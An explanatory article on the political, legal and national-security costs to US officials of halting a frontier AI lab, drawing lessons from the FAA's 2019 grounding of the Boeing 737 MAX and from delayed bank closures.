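# Political and national-security costs of ordering a leading AI firm to halt

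## What a halt order is and what it costs the official who signs it

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop developing, releasing or running a product, either temporarily or permanently. Regulators issue such orders to aircraft makers, banks and drug companies, and since 2023 a few governments have issued them to AI companies too. The highest-stakes cases involve leading labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, and the company took both offline worldwide. US officials can therefore stop a leading lab, but it is unclear how often they will choose to, because an order may slow economic growth, lose them votes or their jobs, or, as many of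 them fear, help China gain on the United States.

### Degrees of halt

Lawmakers who want an AI "kill switch" have mostly not settled what it would turn off, a problem Klaassen and Frazier (2026) raise in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* A government can delay a release, withdraw a model already on sale, stop a lab from using a model internally, or stop the training of a new one. These options differ greatly in their costs and the dangers they address.

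Delaying a release carries the least political risk for the official, since customers lose nothing they already have. In late June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A request is not strictly a halt order, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reasonably argues that a lab that had just watched Anthropic lose two models would not have felt very free to refuse.

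Withdrawal is harsher because people have already built things on the model. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, expects buyers who have seen one sudden shutdown to split their work among vendors and hesitate to use the best American models in critical operations. She also lists steps short of a full shutdown, such as adding safeguards around the one dangerous behavior while the company fixes it, or restricting the model to vetted customers. Withdrawal works only where the developer hosts the model on its own servers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so the government has to act before it is published.

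An order that stops only customer use leaves the lab free to keep running the model on its own code and research. That may be enough if the worry is customer misuse, but it may be useless if the worry is that someone will steal the model or that it will do damage inside the company. Stopping internal use, however, could make the problem harder to fix. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign-national employees, and Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed for the fix.

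A training halt is the most far-reaching kind. It idles or diverts very expensive computers and delays every later product, and outsiders would find it hard to verify because there is no public service to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development as well as deployment in the developers' own policies. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), US senators request the standards and legal authorities behind any restriction on development, release, export, customer access or continued deployment.

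### The bill

Political cost here means whatever an official or government loses by acting. Some of that loss is economic: customers lose output, the lab loses revenue, and investors put their money elsewhere once they learn that an order can suddenly take a product off the market. Officials feel these losses indirectly, through growth figures and angry calls.

A halt order hurts the official electorally because the people it harms notice it more than the people it helps. ProMarket (2021), in an essay on the economist George Stigler, traces to Mancur Olson's work on collective action the argument that a compact group of producers can lobby, finance campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office more easily than scattered consumers can. A halted lab knows how much money it lost, but people whom the halt spared from an accident don't know it, so they won't write to their senators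 in support of the order.

An official who signs a halt order may also face institutional consequences. Legislators can cut the agency's budget, the president can remove its head, and the company can sue. The legal risk is hard to judge. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, sees few clear limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies, while Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave Washington only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Both can be right, since an order that little prevents an official from issuing could still run into serious trouble when a judge reviews it months later.

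National security is unusual here because it can be a reason both for and against a halt. A halt may keep a cyberweapon out of hostile hands. But according to the China argument, slowing or stopping a US lab would give an advantage to China, the rival the official most wants to beat. A halt can also conflict with diplomatic goals. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, pointed out that the June order worked against the administration's own drive to export American AI.

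These worries weigh most when the firm is a national champion, a company whose success a government treats as a national interest, because harm to the firm then counts as harm to the country. Security arguments for protecting such a firm deserve some suspicion. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler discussed US oil import quotas, which the government defended as a wartime precaution and which raised Americans' fuel costs by $5 billion or more a year. He observed that a tariff would have served the same purpose more cheaply, but the quotas suited the refiners better. One can apply his test to any security argument made for a company by asking whether someone who cared only about security would choose the policy.

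### A rule for the official

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that a halt would avert if it is, and C the cost of halting. Society gains from the halt when

p × H > C.

H is the harm *averted*, which can be far smaller than the harm threatened. If criminals can get the same capability from a foreign or open-weight model, halting one US model averts little harm. Maldonado would require the government to show that criminals cannot get the capability elsewhere before it restricts anything.

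The official does a different sum. She will answer for only a share of the harm, call it a, and a share of the cost, call it b. So she halts when

a × p × H > b × C.

As an invented example, suppose p is 10%, H is $50 billion and C is $2 billion. The halt would avert $5 billion of expected harm at a cost of $2 billion, so it is well worth ordering. Now suppose the official will be held responsible for 5% of the harm, because a disaster would come later and many others could be blamed (the company, the attacker, her successor), and for 50% of the cost, because her signature is on the order. She then weighs $0.25 billion of expected harm against $1 billion of cost and declines to sign.

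With these numbers, society should want a halt whenever p, the probability of danger, is above 4%, but the official will not sign the order until p is above 40%.

Officials can also be too quick to halt in this model. If the shares are swapped, so that the official answers for 50% of the harm and 5% of the cost, she will halt at any probability above 0.4%, which is far too low a threshold. A regulator is in roughly that position just after a disaster. An official who is already feuding with the company may gain from halting it, in which case b is negative and she will halt at almost any level of danger. The model is crude, because nobody knows p, the company usually knows more about it than the regulator does, and adding up dollars is a doubtful way to treat a catastrophe. But it does separate two reasons for not halting that people often confuse. If halting a lab would give China a dangerous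 lead, that harm belongs in C, and an official who declines for that reason may be right. The troubling kind of deterrence comes from the gap between a and b.

### Forbearance and capture

The official in the example is practising regulatory forbearance, a regulator's choice not to use a power against a firm that meets the conditions for its use. She has done nothing corrupt, and no lobbyist has approached her. Critics tend to give a stronger explanation, regulatory capture, in which a regulator is steered towards the interests of the industry it oversees.

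*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) counts Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein, who wrote in the 1950s, among the founders of the idea of regulatory capture. Its best-known statement is Stigler's 1971 article, although the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. They want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and fixed prices. His best evidence concerns trucks. In the early 1930s every US state limited their weight, and Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where rail hauls were long enough that trucks did not threaten the railroads. Texas and Louisiana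 protected the railroads more openly. They capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, which did not compete with the railroads.

Carpenter and Moss think a generation of scholars learned the wrong lesson from this kind of work. Stigler proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, but every regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before accepting a claim of capture: an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and intent and action by the industry strong enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Very few cases meet all three requirements. They consider US airline regulation before the 1980s perhaps the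 closest, but even there they have doubts about the industry's role.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. They suspect weak capture is common. Any given failure may also have a more mundane explanation. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* lists laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence.

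The proof is even harder for frontier AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed, but hardly any federal statute covers the safety of frontier models.

### What a US official could use in December 2026

An official can decline to use a power only if she has it. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal survey from July 2024, is still a useful inventory of these powers, and the table draws mainly on it.

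| Power | Possible use against a model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce can require a license at once by sending a company an "is informed" letter | Covers foreign countries and nationals; mostly exempts published software; may not reach remote use of a model |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information; steer chips away from a lab or put other work first | No administration has used the power to allocate resources since the Cold War |
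| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions that involve a foreign country or national | Needs a declared emergency with a substantial foreign source; exempts "informational materials" |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize certain electronic devices, arguably including data centers, in a war or emergency | LawAI found no past use and doubts that courts would stretch it to AI |
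| Procurement rules | Attach safety terms to federal contracts, or label a supplier a security risk | Bites only on federal business and those who want it |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices; past settlements have made companies delete models | Works case by case, and for consumer protection |
| Foreign investment review | Block or unwind a foreign stake in a lab | Does not touch a domestically owned lab's models |

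The Defense Production Act's main authorities are temporary and were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the stopgap funding bill (2026) includes an extension of the act. The bill became law in September and funds the government only until December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

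No statute gives an official a general power to halt a model because it is unsafe. LawAI's short answer to whether existing law could support a full licensing regime was "no." *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise found that no agency had authority to license models, and in May 2026 Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, concluded that the administration could not even compel labs to submit models for vetting. Bills now in Congress would change this. For now, officials have to use powers written for other purposes, which is why Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has only blunt instruments. An official who stretches an export rule to halt a model must also answer for the decision herself, because she can't point to a clear statute from Congress when people complain.

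### What would count as evidence of deterrence

Officials rarely admit that they were afraid to act, so the evidence is usually indirect. The most visible sign is delay relative to peers, when several regulators see the same facts about the same product and the one whose own country makes it acts last. The comparison is good because the facts are roughly the same for each regulator, but it can still mislead, since the late regulator may have had better information or the early ones may have panicked.

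Unused powers are stronger evidence of fear if the regulator's own records show it believed the conditions for action had been met. Without such records, an outsider cannot easily tell fear from honest doubt about the law. This is a serious obstacle in US frontier AI. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models by mid-October 2026, so there was no public threshold that an official could be accused of ignoring.

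The clearest sign that a regulator has been deterred from halting a firm is leniency that follows the regulator's own exposure. For example, a regulator might spare a large company in the months before an election and close it in the months after, though neither the danger nor the harm a closure would do to the public has changed. Leniency that rises with a firm's importance, across many firms with similar faults, is weaker evidence. Halting a larger firm does more harm to society, so a regulator applying the social rule perfectly would also be more lenient with larger firms.

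## The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft, was the last major aviation regulator to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the nearly new jets had crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and 51 other regulators had already acted. The records suggest that fear of hurting a national champion better explains the FAA's handling of Boeing in earlier years than its few days of delay in March. Boeing was the country's largest exporter, and the MAX was its best-selling aircraft, with about 5,000 still on order.

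### The first crash and the FAA's estimate

On October 29, 2018, a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Part of the cause was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added to make a stall less likely. A faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew did not know it existed.

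In early November the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive reminding pilots how to counter such a dive. It also decided that Boeing must redesign the software, but let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. In December FAA staff estimated that without the redesign, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in 30 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, called the decision to let the MAX keep flying a gamble with the public's safety.

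The estimate is less damning than it sounds, because the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If 15 crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft that each fly for 30 years, there is one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years. By that rough calculation, the chance of a crash among the some 400 jets flying from December to July was a little over 2%. An honest official might have thought that risk tolerable, given the billions of dollars a grounding would cost.

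The estimate depended on a guess by FAA staff that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. If only 90 did, the same calculation gives a risk of over 20%. The Transportation Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, later found that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react in abnormal situations, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

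In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance allows four seconds. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of sharing this result with the FAA.

It is also unclear whether the FAA's leaders ever weighed the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he did not know the details, and the agency refused to tell the committee who had seen it. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off." This looks more like misplaced confidence than fear. They thought p, the probability of danger in the official's rule, was low, partly because the company had kept evidence from them.

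### Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft

Under a program that Congress had expanded, the FAA let specially authorized Boeing employees approve much of the company's own design work. FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), its testimony to Congress two months after the second crash, defended the arrangement on the grounds that the agency still identified all the safety standards and made all the key decisions. But the FAA could hardly make those decisions well about a system it did not understand. Insurance Journal (2020), citing the Inspector General's timeline, reported that the FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first saw how the whole system worked.

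The DOT Office of Inspector General gave its verdict in the title of its report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, Boeing's engineers did most of the work of proving that the MAX met federal rules, and they did not reveal critical details to the FAA.

The House committee called all this regulatory capture. Republican members dismissed its report as "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also critical. It found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was re-examining the MAX after the crashes.

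This case comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three requirements for a finding of capture. The public interest is clear enough, since an airliner should not crash because one sensor fails. The FAA's practice departed from that interest, and Boeing had worked to play down MCAS with regulators. It is harder to know whether the FAA would have caught the flaw if its own staff had done the work.

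### March 10 to 13, 2019

On Sunday, March 10, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed all 157 people on board.

China grounded the aircraft on Monday, but that evening the FAA issued a notice to foreign regulators that the MAX remained airworthy. The agency acknowledged press reports of similarities to the Lion Air crash but said it had no data on which "to draw any conclusions or take any actions."

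On Tuesday Singapore, Australia, Britain, France and Germany joined China in suspending MAX flights. The European Union's aviation agency, which usually follows the FAA, then suspended them across Europe. It acknowledged that it was too early to say what had caused the crash and called the ban a precaution, according to The Points Guy, a travel site.

Pressure to ground the aircraft was also building in the United States. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists senators as politically far apart as Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz among the supporters of grounding. Flight attendants' unions also supported it, but the head of the Southwest pilots' union backed the aircraft. At 6:10 p.m., the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, announced that its review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft."

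On Wednesday morning Boeing asked Bahrami to join an urgent call. Its staff overlaid the flight paths of the Ethiopian and Lion Air jets to show him how similar they were. They also told him that searchers had found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, the only position in which MCAS operates. Bahrami recalled walking to Elwell's office and telling him, "we need to ground the fleet."

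Canada, which had also held off, banned the MAX late that morning because of new data. Less than three hours later, President Trump announced the United States was grounding it too, and the FAA issued its order at 3 p.m. US airlines operated 74 of the 387 jets then in service.

### The call to Trump

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had called Trump on Tuesday. He told the president again that Boeing considered the MAX safe, according to a company spokesman quoted in CNN's *Trump speaks to Boeing CEO following tweets on airline technology* (2019). AFP's *One year after Lion Air crash, Boeing 737 MAX jets remains grounded* (2019) reported that Muilenburg hung up thinking he had the president's backing.

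People were right to be suspicious when Boeing's chief executive lobbied Trump, the FAA's ultimate boss, two days after a fatal crash. But the call cannot explain the FAA's original position, which the agency had published the day before, on Monday. At most, the call helped keep the MAX flying for one more day. It is unknown whether Trump passed Boeing's message on to the FAA. The Inspector General read the FAA's emails from those days and found support for the agency's claim that it had been waiting for data, although a phone call from the White House might not have left a trace in them.

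The president's call with Muilenburg shows that a national champion's access may be worth little once the politics have turned against it. By Tuesday night, senators of both parties, several close allies and many frightened passengers opposed keeping the MAX in the air. Grounding it had become the easier choice for the president, whatever he had told Muilenburg.

### Was the FAA waiting for data?

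FAA officials have said that they wanted evidence linking the two crashes before they acted, and much of the record supports this. They received the first flight data on Monday, but it was too coarse to compare with the detailed data from Lion Air. Some early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS might not be the cause. Better evidence arrived on Wednesday, and the FAA issued the grounding order within hours.

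Canada's behavior is perhaps the best support for this account. The MAX was not a Canadian product, yet Canada's transport minister also thought it too early to act on Tuesday and changed his mind on Wednesday morning. If two regulators with such different stakes in Boeing waited for the same thing, their stakes probably don't explain the wait.

But some of the FAA's own engineers, in the Seattle office that oversees Boeing, recommended grounding the MAX while the investigation went on. The Independent's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reported the Inspector General's account of one engineer's preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An official said this implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. The engineer never finished the analysis, and managers did not review it, because detailed flight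 data was missing.

At that rate, three days of flying carried about a 1.4% chance of another crash, and less as other countries grounded their jets. A short wait for decisive evidence can be worth a risk of that size. The FAA's public statements are harder to defend. Elwell announced that the agency's review "shows no systemic performance issues" in the same few days that his engineers were recommending a grounding. He could have said that the agency did not yet know whether the crashes shared a cause.

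Wallace reported in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* that the Inspector General found the FAA's wait "aligned with its typical processes" but concluded that those processes were outdated. The Inspector General also recommended that the FAA document how it makes such urgent decisions, according to HSToday.

A deeper objection to the FAA's account is that the agency wanted evidence that the MAX was unsafe before grounding it. European regulators were missing the same data, but they wanted evidence that the plane was safe before letting it fly. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on itself will tend to favor the manufacturer without being asked to, and its staff may become so used to doing this that they see it as rigor.

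### Two faster groundings

The FAA has sometimes put the burden of proving safety on airlines instead. In January 2013 batteries on two Boeing 787s, then a new model, overheated and gave off smoke. Nobody died. The FAA grounded the 787 that month and told airlines to "demonstrate to the Federal Aviation Administration that the batteries are safe." The agency approved changes and let the aircraft fly again after more than three months. Accident investigators did not finish their report on the first battery fire until November 2014.

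The FAA moved even faster in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Again nobody died, and the agency grounded about 171 similar jets the next day.

The FAA's groundings of the 787 in 2013 and the MAX 9 in 2024 show that it is willing to halt a Boeing aircraft, but deference may still lead it to demand more proof when the evidence is ambiguous and a grounding would be expensive. In 2013 and 2024 it knew which part had failed, but in March 2019 it did not yet know that the two crashes shared a cause. The 2013 and 2024 groundings also cost less, because few 787s were in service in 2013 and the FAA could clear each MAX 9 after an inspection. Airlines were flying the MAX 9 again within three weeks, whereas the 2019 grounding lasted 20 months.

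Another reason the 2024 case is weak evidence about how the FAA behaved in 2019 is that, by 2024, every senior official at the agency knew how waiting had damaged its reputation the last time. The share of a disaster for which an official would be held responsible, a in the official's rule, had therefore risen a great deal.

The FAA's quick action after the MAX 9 blowout did not mean that it was supervising Boeing well. Nine months after the blowout, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the agency's processes for catching and fixing production problems were ineffective. A regulator needs less political courage to stop a company after the public has seen a hole in the side of an aircraft than to spend years demanding more of it when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

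The three-day delay in grounding the 737 MAX in 2019 seems to have had more to do with the evidence the FAA usually required before acting than with fear of Boeing. The agency's deference to Boeing did more damage earlier, when it relied on the company to judge its own work and then had to make decisions about MCAS without knowing enough about it.

### The effect of foreign regulators acting first

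Once dozens of countries had banned the MAX, most of the fleet was already idle, so a US order cost Boeing less than it would have on the Sunday of the crash. The bans also meant that if US officials alone kept the MAX flying and it crashed again, they would take nearly all the blame rather than share it with other regulators.

It is uncertain how much the foreign bans influenced the FAA, because the new evidence and the Canadian ban arrived on the same morning. Bahrami's account of the decision mentions only the evidence. Officials at the time "expressed frustration" that foreign authorities were acting without data, according to Sawt Beirut International's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, so they evidently did not see the bans as a reason to follow. The bans may have mainly influenced Trump and the senators, who were not used to waiting for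 flight data.

Being last to ground the 737 MAX hurt the FAA's standing abroad. Other countries had long accepted its judgments about US aircraft more or less automatically, but *Last to ground the Max a Year Ago, FAA's global status shaken* (Levin, Ryan and Philip, 2020) described how that trust had weakened a year later. European regulators were taking a leading role in checking the FAA's work on the MAX and might run extra checks on future US designs, which would raise the industry's costs. Canada argued openly with the FAA over pilot training. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, thought the decline had begun long before, as Airbus and the European regulator grew, and he is probably right that the MAX only sped it up. The FAA's certification failures also contributed, along with the three-day delay in grounding the plane.

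China gained from the delay. On the morning of March 13, *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World* (Palazzo and Whitley, 2019) reported that Britain and Australia had broken with convention by not following the FAA, which helped to legitimize China's early decision to ground the plane. A RAND engineer told the reporters that China wanted its regulator to be seen as a gold standard like the FAA. Chinese airlines did not fly the MAX again until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA had cleared it, although trade disputes may account for part of that wait. The United States lost standing to China by failing to halt an American product promptly, whereas the usual argument is that halting one would help China.

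The delay also saved Boeing little. The aircraft still stood idle for 20 months, and the crashes and grounding cost the company an estimated $20 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees. Southwest Airlines alone lost $830 million in operating income in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief* (2019). By then the FAA was less deferential to Boeing and checked the redesigned software itself instead of delegating the job to the company. FAA (2021) describes how the agency worked with foreign regulators to review the aircraft before it returned to service in November 2020.

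### How far the precedent carries over to AI

An official deciding whether to halt a frontier model would share the FAA's worst problem, which was that Boeing knew more about the danger than the agency did. Boeing had one simulator result that could have changed the FAA's estimate. A leading lab has thousands of internal test results, and the government sees those the lab chooses or agrees to show it.

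Airlines that lost the MAX could fly older jets or buy from Airbus, so the grounding was expensive but air traffic continued. Most customers of a halted AI model could also switch to another lab's product. The two cases differ in who benefits. Airbus is European, and an American president could tolerate its winning some orders, but when officials consider halting an AI lab, the rival they have in mind is China.

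AI also has fewer peer regulators than aviation. The 51 regulators that grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did had legal power over the aircraft in their airspace and a shared international framework for judging whether it was safe. Few governments can test a frontier model to the same standard. Some governments outside Washington, including Italy's and California's, have acted against US AI products, but a foreign ban on a product does not stop a lab from training the next one in the United States. Other regulators are therefore unlikely to embarrass a hesitant US official by stopping a training run first.

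Within three days of the second crash, the FAA had satellite tracks, wreckage and a previous accident to compare them with, and its engineers could measure the risk against a written guideline. An AI official has no such guideline. If she adopted the FAA's rule and waited for evidence linking two disasters, she could not act until the second had happened. That may be bearable when each disaster is a plane crash and regulators can find and ground every remaining aircraft within days. The rule is much worse for a model that thieves might copy, because an order to the lab would not stop anyone from using the copies.

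## Bank regulators and banks too important to close

Aviation regulators ground fleets too rarely for anyone to measure statistically how much political fear slows them down. Bank supervisors, however, have closed thousands of banks, and economists have used the closure dates to estimate how long officials put off closing banks they had good grounds to close. The delays are long and expensive, and bribery or lobbying explains less of them than one might expect.

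A bank can stay open while insolvent, meaning that it owes more than its assets are worth. As Brown and Dinç point out in *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), it can use new deposits to pay old debts until the government intervenes. Insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money. An official who closes the bank causes immediate job losses and an immediate bill for the insurance fund. If she leaves it open, which is called forbearance, the bank may recover, and if it doesn't, the extra losses may come after a successor has taken over. Meanwhile, the bank's owners have a strong incentive to make very risky bets, which economists call gambling for resurrection, because the owners keep the winnings and the insurer covers most of the losses.

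### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were US lenders that took in short-term deposits and made long fixed-rate home loans. When interest rates shot up around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the separate fund that insured thrifts had $6.3 billion.

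The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, loosened its rules in ways that made the problem look smaller. It cut the minimum capital (assets minus debts) from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. It let thrifts spread some losses over ten years and count the part not yet recognized as an asset. It also relaxed its rules on goodwill, an accounting entry that a healthy thrift recorded when it took over an insolvent one. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67% of the industry's capital under the Board's rules.

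Many officials sincerely believed the thrifts would recover once interest rates fell. Rates fell, and the industry was profitable again in 1983, but the number of insolvent thrifts climbed to 705 by 1985. Deregulation had allowed thrifts to make riskier loans, and the Board had too few examiners to watch them. It generally had only five enforcement lawyers through 1984, so it pursued only its strongest cases.

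Between 1986 and 1995 the government closed or otherwise resolved 1,043 thrifts. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. Delay accounts for only part of the increase from $25 billion, since a property slump and a change in tax law also ruined thrifts that had been solvent in 1983. But the regulator had left hundreds of insolvent thrifts free to gamble on that property market. The abstract of *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L ...* adds that senior officials had a personal motive for understating the losses, because doing so protected their reputations and careers.

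### Elections, weak neighbors and lenient examiners

The thrift crisis is a single case, and officials could blame an empty insurance fund for leaving thrifts open. Elections provide better evidence that politics deters closures, because an election changes how much a closure would hurt a politician without changing the bank's condition.

*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) tracks the largest banks in 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of 164 private banks. They were much less likely to do so before an election than after one, even when the paper controls for the state of the economy and of the bank.

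Their 2011 paper used the same banks to test whether governments also hesitate when many banks are weak. Governments took over or closed banks at a rate about 15% to 40% higher where the country's other banks were fairly healthy than where they were fairly weak. This reluctance was stronger for larger banks and for governments with larger budget deficits. The result held after they controlled for contagion, though fear of a financial panic might still explain some of it. The link with deficits suggests that governments were also avoiding the cost of intervening.

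Actual closures were rare. In 34 of the 40 cases, the government took over the bank and kept it running, so officials could have acted against many of the others without closing any branches.

US officials behave similarly. Liu and Ngo (2014), in *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, used differences in when states elect governors to study 1,966 bank failures between 1976 and 2010. They estimated that a bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before a governor's election. The whole effect came from states where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the legislature, so divided government seems to make such favors harder to arrange.

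The 45% figure depends heavily on the statistical model. The raw counts for 1934 to 2012 are nearly equal, with 941 banks failing in the year before an election and 963 in the year after. Outside the two big crises the gap is clear, with 236 failures before elections and 386 after. During the crises more banks failed before elections than after, perhaps because the worst months happened to come before elections.

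Liu and Ngo give an example of politicians delaying a bank's closure. In January 2009 the FDIC tried to seize AmTrust, a Cleveland thrift that had missed a deadline to raise capital. A local congressman and the mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure. The FDIC seized AmTrust 11 months later, after its common equity had fallen by $667 million, and the failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion.

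Many bank supervisors are lenient even without pressure from the White House. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the grades that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. The two take turns inspecting each bank on a schedule fixed by law, and both apply the same rules and grade the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in deep trouble). Because the schedule does not depend on the bank's health, any consistent difference in grades must come from the examiners. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners.

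States with more lenient state examiners had more bank failures, and the assets of their failed banks sold at steeper discounts. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the "revolving door" explanation, in which examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. Local unemployment explained the leniency best, followed by a shortage of money and trained staff. State examiners seem to have acted out of a well-meant concern for the borrowers and employees whom strictness would hurt, which can happen without regulatory capture.

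### Taking the choice away from the supervisor

In 1991 Congress tried to solve the problem with prompt corrective action, which requires increasingly strict measures as a bank's capital ratio falls. A bank that drops below the minimum must submit a plan to raise capital, and its supervisor must restrict its growth. Once a bank is "critically undercapitalized," regulators have 90 days to resolve it, as *Fixing prompt corrective action* explains. In the official's rule, the law should lower b, the share of the cost she answers for, because she can tell an angry senator that Congress required her to act.

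The system's first big test went badly. More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never entered the process. The severity of the crisis partly excuses this result, and nobody knows how large the losses would have been without the law.

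The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded that supervisors had applied the law properly and that the law's weakness was that its triggers relied on capital. Loans go bad before capital falls, and a bank's managers have some say over when to admit that a loan is bad. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, on average for over a year, yet GAO found that regulators often did nothing until the last days.

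The capital ratio also depends on examiners' willingness to demand write-downs. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that corrections to banks' accounts after examinations explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. Congress limited regulators' discretion to delay closures but left examiners plenty of room to delay write-downs, which keeps the ratio from falling to the level that triggers prompt corrective action. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 went through prompt corrective action first.

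Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated that the FDIC might have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of its costs, if it had closed 433 banks earlier than it did between 2007 and 2014. Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, attributed delays to a wish to put off costs, political influence and a reluctance to close the largest and smallest troubled banks.

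Silicon Valley Bank never set off any of the system's triggers. It had put its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital ratio, so on paper it was well capitalized. Supervisors understood the danger in general. According to a Becker Friedman Institute research summary, in 2022 they downgraded exposed banks for liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, but were no more likely to downgrade them for capital or management.

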